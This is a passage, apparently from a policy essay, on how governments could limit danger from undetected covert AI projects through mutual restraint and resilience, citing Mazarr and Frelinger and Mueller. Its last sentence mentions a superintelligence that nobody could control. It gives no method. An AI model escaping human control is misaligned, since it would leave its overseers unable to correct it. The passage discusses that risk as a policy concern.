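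Governments can also reduce the danger from a covert project they fail to detect. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also favours resilience, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. In the formula, a country that could better withstand a rival's AI would gain less from a strike, so its threshold for striking would rise and it could wait for better evidence. Resilience would not help much against a superintelligence that nobody could control, the case MIRI fears most.
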